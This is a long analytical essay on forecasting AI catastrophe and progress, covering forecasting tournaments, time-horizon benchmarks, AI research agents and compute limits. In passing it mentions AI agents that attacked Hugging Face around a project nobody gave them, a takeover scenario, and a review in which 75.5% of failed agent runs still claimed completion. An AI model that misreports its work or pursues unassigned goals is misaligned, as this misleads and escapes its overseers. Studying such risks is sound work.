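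All of these predictions have failed, but that is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Some predictions also fail because people act on them, and programmers did spend years repairing old software before 2000. A few years without a catastrophe are also only weak evidence against a moderate forecast. Someone who in late 2022 put the risk at 10% over twenty years, or about 0.5% a year, would have given a 98% chance of no catastrophe in the next four years. A firm sceptic would have given nearly 100%, so the four years that passed without one give a likelihood ratio of about 0.98. A year without a takeover would be stronger evidence against Christiano's estimate of about 10% for the coming year, but the ratio would still be about 0.9.

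Very fast transformations are rare too. Williams begins his case for doubt with this point, because the superintelligence perspective predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. Steam power, electricity and the computer each took decades to change how most people worked. That history justifies starting with a low probability, but good evidence can overcome it. If a reader starts at 1% and then learns something twenty times as likely if AI transforms the world quickly than if it does so slowly, the probability rises to about 17%.

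### Choosing the comparison class

A base rate depends on which past cases count as similar. Sceptics usually treat AI as a new technology, while people who forecast catastrophe are more likely to treat it as a more capable competitor to humans. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much this choice matters. If something has happened in s of n past cases, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2).

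| Comparison class | Cases | Catastrophes | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable inventions (a round number) | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | About 24 | 0 | 4% |
| Other kinds of human alive when *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa | At least 4 | All died out | 83% |

None of these figures is a serious estimate of the risk. Even the count of zero catastrophes from general-purpose technologies is arguable. Ocean-going ships carried the diseases that killed most of the people of the Americas after 1492, and counting that as a catastrophe doubles the estimate from 4% to 8%. The comparison with other human species also has problems, because researchers still argue about why the Neanderthals died out, and because people choose how to build and train AI, whereas the Neanderthals had no say in how *Homo sapiens* turned out. Still, a reader who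 gives the thousand inventions 95% of the weight and the comparison with other human species 5% gets a risk of about 4%, nearly all of it from that comparison.

The main difficulty is therefore judging how well each reference class fits. The kind of AI Narayanan and Kapoor expect belongs in the same class as electricity. A superintelligence with its own aims would have little in common with electricity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already organised themselves around a project nobody gave them, which no earlier technology could do. Anyone who uses only the technology class is assuming that superintelligence won't arrive or won't have its own aims, and both assumptions are disputed.

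### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters' estimates are another kind of outside view. The most careful attempt to collect them was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

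Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, next in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's reasoning. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on this. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations and for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. Longer-range questions, which ran as far as 2100, would resolve too late to award prizes for accuracy, so on these participants were also scored on how well they predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters.

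| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| By 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| By 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's view in four months of discussion. A smaller Forecasting Research Institute project in 2023 brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and their estimates remained as far apart as 20% and 0.12%.

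Some of the gap probably has little to do with AI. The institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so they may think the world is more fragile than others do.

Differences over timing account for another part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the economy as profoundly, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%. The gap narrowed from ninefold to little more than twofold because the superforecasters were more sceptical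 about the timing than about the danger.

All of these small numbers are unreliable. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in …") gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities, so the answer format probably affects them less, but nobody has measured this.

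### Scoring the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Four of the questions concerned AI tests, and both groups had expected much slower progress on them than occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
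|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, and it favours the experts in all four cases. Multiplying the ratios to get about 65 would be a mistake, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four. Together, the four cases provide little more evidence than one good observation.

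Expertise was less useful for forecasting green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, and the experts were again further off. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in general, which would explain why their forecasts were better on AI but worse on hydrogen.

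The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend will continue. The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk. The superforecasters' miss on the Olympiad is a good reason to distrust their forecasts of when AI will advance, but a much weaker reason to replace their 0.38% estimate with the experts' 3%.

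### Forecasts of progress since then

Forecasters and experts have underestimated AI progress outside the tournament too. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and they guessed too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that forecasters guessed too low again in his contest for 2023. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, machine-learning experts thought it would take years for AI to write a decent high-school history essay.

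Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a further 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July.

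The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, as Williams notes, AI produced a computer-checked proof that appears to solve one of the Millennium problems, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted anything like this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

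Todd is not a neutral scorer, because many of the forecasts he graded were his own and he had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he found that he had been too cautious as well, and the test scores and revenue figures don't depend on his judgement.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has one of the better records. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of the next five years of AI, and Williams thinks it has aged remarkably well. He was also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and, in one ending, kills nearly everyone. Todd cites an assessment that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, though it comes from the scenario's own authors. At that pace, an event set for the end of 2027 would happen between the spring of 2028 and early 2029. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. Its fictional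 leading company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

This is an impressive record for a forecast that many people dismissed as science fiction, but it covers only the early events. Good predictions about revenue and coding agents do little to confirm the misaligned takeover that the forecast places later.

### Missed predictions of rapid change

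Enthusiasts have also made predictions that failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades loud public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction of the Olympiad gold medal was correct. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

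Todd judges the heads of AI companies less harshly, calling them only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. The two verdicts are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late is still wrong if judged by its deadline. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are also a poor sample.

Driverless cars were later still. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021, and in 2019 Musk predicted a million robotaxis within about a year. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they arrived well behind those schedules and in far smaller numbers. Predictions about jobs have been no more accurate. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two, and more than a decade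 later most of those jobs still exist.

Most forecasters in Todd's review expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. So people who expected fast progress have better predicted AI's capabilities, while people who expected limited impact have better predicted its economic effects. The economic record is the more relevant of the two for a catastrophe that depends on AI running armies and bureaucracies. It is less relevant to a takeover that starts inside a laboratory, because that could happen before most firms had changed how they work.

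### What experts expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, meaning affordable AI that could outperform all but the best professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming this happened this century, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

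The same survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked about the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. Both groups expected about three and a half hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at three hours and six minutes. The superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks by 2028 and the experts by 2030, so the superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical group about AI capabilities.

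Questions about what a panel will agree on are easy to misread. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel, after a critic found an error in how it had presented one such question.

In May and June the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. The median was 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These estimates are close to the 2.13% and 12% that superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave in 2022. That may be a coincidence, since the participants were different, but it fits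 the idea that much of the old disagreement was about how fast AI would progress.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much more alarming figures. It describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and answer again. In late 2025, 272 experts rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. For dangerous capabilities, such as AI that can deceive people or design weapons, the average was 21.5%. Even with practical, affordable precautions, they put no risk below 5%.

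"Catastrophic" has a much lower threshold here than in the tournament, which required about 800 million deaths. Here, an outcome qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses (less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina), or serious damage to democracy or privacy across a whole civilisation. The 24 risks also overlap, so adding up the percentages would not give the probability that at least one turns out catastrophically, and nobody asked the experts for that probability.

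The Delphi panel's estimates look high even for the harms the study asked about. The panel gave one category of risk alone a 21.5% chance by late 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel about an event requiring far fewer deaths, in which AI killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Together those imply about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi figure may be higher partly because the study counted harm to institutions and reported averages, which a few very worried experts can pull up. The study is useful for ranking risks, but its percentages are weak evidence of the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity or permanently ends human control.

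Surveys of AI researchers are also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question, without changing the definition, can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

### Whether skill at forecasting carries over

Good forecasters have real skill. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, where predicted probabilities generally matched how often the events happened. But the questions ran for hours to years, and the researchers found systematic bias in some of the areas that matter most. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether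 people with short-range skill can forecast over long ranges. AI hasn't solved this problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, but researchers still have to find out how quickly that success fades on other kinds of question.

People who foresaw the last five years of progress in AI capabilities deserve more trust on some steps of the argument for catastrophe, such as when companies will be able to build strategic agents and how eagerly they will do so. But the disagreement about risk is mainly about alignment and recovery from failure, and the benchmark forecasts didn't test anyone's judgement about those.

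Because the superforecasters' dates were wrong, the same reasoning suggests that the fairer estimate to use is the one they gave on the assumption that AGI is coming. That estimate was a 1% risk of extinction by 2100, which is still low but more than four times their estimate without the assumption. They may also have imagined a tamer kind of AGI than the systems now in view. Some forecasters with strong records are more worried. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one commenter pointed out that the forecasting team Samotsvety, which had done very well in recent contests, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that a handful of examples proves little.

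### Selection and incentives

Many experts on AI risk chose the field because they were already worried about it. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

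Superforecasters were selected differently, mostly for their accuracy on short-range questions about politics and economics. Predicting the status quo is usually right on such questions, but that habit hurt their forecasts on AI. The tournament's scoring may also have made them look better than they were. Superforecasters who were best at guessing other participants' answers tended to give even lower risks, with a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters' advantage in guessing came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who often talk to each other. In both groups, agreement among people who share friends and reading lists is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers.

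Financial incentives favour different conclusions about AI. AI executives benefit from predicting fast progress because they raise capital by promising powerful systems, and even a warning about danger can advertise how powerful the product is. They also benefit from telling regulators and customers that the danger is under control. Safety organisations depend on donors who fear a catastrophe, and professional sceptics depend on readers who enjoy hearing that AI is hype. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations they make forecasts about. The core team of the Delphi study declared no competing interests, though some of the study's experts may work for organisations that have them.

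We can use the likelihood ratio to discount for all this. Suppose an executive who is raising money would predict rapid progress 90% of the time if it were coming and 70% of the time if it weren't (these numbers are also invented). The prediction then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. A statement against the speaker's own interests deserves more weight. One example is the call by Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member, for laboratories to pause work on their training algorithms.

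A forecaster's record, where one exists, is a better guide than their motives. Company leaders had strong reasons to exaggerate, but since early 2025, anyone who took their predicted dates and added up to a year would have done better than the superforecasters. Nobody has a comparable record on catastrophe, so how far to discount those forecasts has to be a matter of judgement.

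## Whether technical limits will stop or slow AI progress

People who bet against progress in AI capabilities since 2021 have mostly lost, but even a long trend can end. Sceptics have proposed three kinds of limits. Limits of principle would make superintelligence, or reasoning by language models, impossible. Limits of method would last until somebody found a new way to build AI. Limits of supply would come from shortages of chips, electricity, data or money. A limit of principle could rule out the usual route to catastrophe, while a shortage of electricity might only delay it.

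### Limits of principle

LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell develops the reasoning in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and a training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more likely. People learn by acting on the world, and they have bodies, drives and something at stake. Mitchell thinks the models' strange errors show that any picture of the world they have formed is unlike ours.

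Language models have solved problems that nobody had solved in writing, which they should be unable to do if this difference stopped them from reasoning. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

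LeCun and Browning's sentence may still be literally true, but it no longer describes the systems that companies build, because developers no longer train their models on language alone. They add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In *「超知能」近づく？*, an essay for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender object separately that the mathematical results AI companies advertised over the summer of 2026 were less novel than they looked. That is a fair complaint about publicity and credit, but a proof that borrows from earlier work still requires reasoning.

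Newport's doubt that superintelligence is possible goes further, but not knowing how to build something is weak evidence that it can't exist. Computer scientists sometimes prove limits. OpenAI, for example, released a proof that the fastest way to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026). Nobody has proved anything similar about intelligence. Some things, such as the weather a year from now, would probably defeat any machine, but superintelligence only has to be much better than people, and there is no good reason to think people are near the limit of what is possible in science or strategy. A proof that they are would revive the argument, and so would years in which models made no progress on an important kind of reasoning.

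### Limits of method

Newport's claim that superintelligence needs many key innovations, not just larger language models, is more plausible. Some people who build AI share part of this view. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

Mitchell calls the result jagged intelligence, meaning that skill at one task doesn't predict skill at a similar one. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, and models did much worse on them than on the plain versions. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days and five of Sunday's are smaller than average, which doesn't change how many he has. Mitchell also distrusts the benchmarks that companies use to show progress. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training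 data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, so it had probably seen many of the earlier answers.

Memorised answers cannot explain AI proofs of open problems. These proofs don't refute Mitchell, though, because she predicts that AI's abilities will be uneven, and a system that can prove a famous theorem may still make mistakes that a child wouldn't. Her prediction of uneven ability doesn't include a limit on how capable AI can become.

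Newport's claim that scale is not enough has turned out partly right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. On the other three, the speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and on those measures they have improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. So progress did need something besides larger models, and developers found it within two years of ChatGPT's release.

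Newport also points out that many impressive AI systems, including those that drive cars and predict the shapes of proteins, have little to do with language models. That weakens his case for a limit, because AI could keep advancing by other methods if language models stalled.

His argument would gain support if the recent speed-up proved to be a one-off. At the start of 2026, some analysts expected this, with progress returning to its older, slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning had begun as a small part of the cost of training, so developers could expand it very quickly, but they couldn't keep up that rate for long once it used a large share of their chips.

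### How time horizons work

The best-known test of that prediction is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and a program checks the results. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

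P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the formula gives 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. As an invented example, suppose h is eight hours and β is 1. The agent should then complete 80% of two-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is two hours. It should complete only 20% of 32-hour tasks.

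An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. It does not mean that an agent can do a professional's daily job, because the people METR times are more like new hires, with no knowledge of the project, and the tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

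The predicted slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, or a little more than threefold growth a year. Since 2024 it has doubled every three to four months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year, and says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes. Over the next fifteen months, the older trend would have raised that to about ten hours and the newer one to about 41.

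The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

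Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was easier to achieve than it looked, but this can't explain the recent growth, which took place well above 30 minutes.

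By early 2026 the best models were finishing most of METR's tasks, which made the models hard to tell apart. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

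METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the rest of the title, METR describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Timing people on a month-long task is expensive, and the longer a project runs, the more its success is a matter of opinion. This is a problem for both forecasts because there is less and less evidence at the level of ability they disagree about.

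### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

The strongest technical argument left to sceptics is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results a computer can check. If a program must pass a test, for example, a computer can check millions of attempts at writing it. An open-ended task, such as choosing a research direction, has no automatic check, and the results may take months to arrive. Progress could therefore be very fast in mathematics and programming but slow in most of science, business, politics and war. Unlike the claim that language models can't reason, this argument fits AI's record in 2026.

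METR's new tests support the view that AI models do less well on tasks whose results are hard to verify. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI that its researchers could use, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR described the designs from newer models, such as Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar".

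AI agents' performance is also uneven in OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a finished model).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks data like these refute forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He used a general index of AI ability to estimate METR-style horizons, and got 26.7 hours at 80% success for the leading models of September. His figures imply that the 80% horizon on tasks from real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. When he instead used estimates for the models each company had measured, the gaps between the two horizons were smaller but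 still 33-fold and 41-fold.

These gaps are large, but an 80% threshold exaggerates them if some of the tasks are impossible. If a fifth of employees' requests can't be done, even a perfect agent will only just reach 80%. Task length probably isn't the main reason an agent fails if it completes nearly half of its two-to-four-hour tasks but can't reliably complete 15-minute ones. Vague instructions, missing context and poor judgement are more likely explanations. Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do in a real workplace, but weaker evidence that the gap will stay this large.

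### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents' research judgement directly, in a project called CRUX. They chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent could not remember or look up the findings. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model has changed in character.

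An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper, $3,000 to spend on running the model, credit for experiments and full web access. It had five days, later extended to six. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. Before the experiment, the median estimate among 12 collaborators was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

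The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help, although nine of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck in errors. Their first ideas resembled the human authors' own, but they abandoned them after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Another tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no method of that kind could work.

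The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. Over about 15 rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made similar mistakes but spent all its money in just over two days.

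AI models have misjudged when work is finished in other cases too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, reports 849 failed runs by ten models using the coding tool Claude Code, of which 641 (75.5%) still ended with a message that the work was complete.

CRUX is a small experiment, with two papers and five runs, including the pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Several of the leading researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is near. Even so, good papers would probably have scored higher than 1 and 2. The age of the model is a bigger problem. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. Developers have since released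 much stronger models.

The AI reviewers may matter more for future progress than the rejections do. If AI can reliably tell good research from bad, developers can use its verdicts as rewards to train research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues point out this possibility but couldn't confirm it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

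### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against a lasting gap. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it consists of 240 real freelance projects worth an average of $600 each. Human graders compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. Most of these projects can't be checked automatically.

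| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The first four figures are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic reported the last when it released Fable 5.2. In the same Anthropic results, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, on work that requires human judgement to grade. The model that failed in CRUX scored 8.3%, about a fifth of the current best, so its failure is weak evidence of what today's models can do.

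Fable 5.2 still falls short on most of the projects. The index also doesn't test part of what made CRUX hard. Researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking and notice when an approach has failed, whereas freelancers work from a brief in which the client has set out what they want. The index shows AI getting much better at open-ended work that someone else has defined, but there is much less evidence about whether AI's judgement is improving as fast.

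### Chips, electricity, data and money

Even with the right methods, developers need more and more compute. The amount used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this growth could continue until about 2030, when a single training run could use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's did. It expected electricity and chip manufacturing to be the tightest constraints.

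In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training run would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one. The International Energy Agency expected all the world's data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2024 but just under 3% of global consumption. The world can generate that much electricity, but delivering several gigawatts to a few sites within a few years is harder because power stations and transmission lines take a long time to build.

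Money could become the tighter constraint at about the same time. If spending kept growing at its recent pace, it would reach trillions of dollars soon after 2030. Investors would probably pay that much only if revenue kept growing very quickly. They are still willing to pay, and Newsroom America describes Anthropic's recent stock-market listing as a blockbuster.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun, and AI progress has not obviously slowed, partly because models trained with reinforcement learning generate their own training data. But reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers, so a shortage of text could widen the gap between how well models do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

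A limit on supply would slow the growth of compute, and the resulting delay would depend on what else improves. Suppose superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of the largest training run in 2030. If compute grew fourfold a year, developers would reach that level in about 3.3 years. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, they would need 11.4 years, a delay of about eight. But better methods have also been cutting the compute needed for a given result by roughly two-thirds each year. If that continued in both cases, the waits would be 1.9 and 3.1 years, a delay of just over a year.

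The true delay would probably be between one and eight years, because researchers need compute to find better methods. AI may help them find those methods faster, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much it already does. If the largest training runs stopped growing for two years and progress slowed with them, that would be evidence of a serious supply limit. Cancelled data centres would be an early sign.

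### Telling a stop from a delay

Claims that AI is "hitting a wall" are hard to test because there is no agreed scale of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has steps of equal size like the degrees on the Celsius scale. Progress can look flat on one benchmark and steep on another, so a test has to start from particular tasks.

A reasonable way to test whether a claimed limit will stop progress or only slow it is to choose a task that the limit rules out, keep the standard for success fixed, and track successive models for at least two years. At the recent rate, training compute grows about sixteenfold in that time. If models steadily improve at the task, the limit only slows progress, and the rate of improvement gives a rough idea of how long the delay will last. If they don't improve despite the extra compute and at least one major change of method,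 the limit may stop progress. A proof that the task is impossible would show that the limit is permanent.

By this rule, the limits on freelance work and on designing evaluations both look like delays, though METR has only a year of evidence on designing evaluations. Shortages of chips and electricity are delays too, since companies can build more factories and power stations. It is still unclear whether the limit on original research is a delay, because CRUX has tested it at only one point in time. Giving Fable 5.2 the central questions of some new unpublished papers would provide a second data point.

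A delay of a few years affects near-term forecasts more than long-term ones. A three-year delay would make Christiano's estimate of about a 10% risk of takeover in the coming year far too high. It would change a forecast for 2045 much less, unless people used the time to make AI safer.

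## Whether AI can speed up its own development

Lawmaking, safety research and changes in working habits all take calendar time. If AI progress doubles its pace, a government that needs three years to write and enforce a rule will face six years' worth of progress, at the old rate, by the time it finishes, or thirty years' worth if the pace rises tenfold. Recursive self-improvement could therefore weaken every other limiting factor at once, including most technical limits, since AI might solve in a year a problem that would have taken human researchers a decade.

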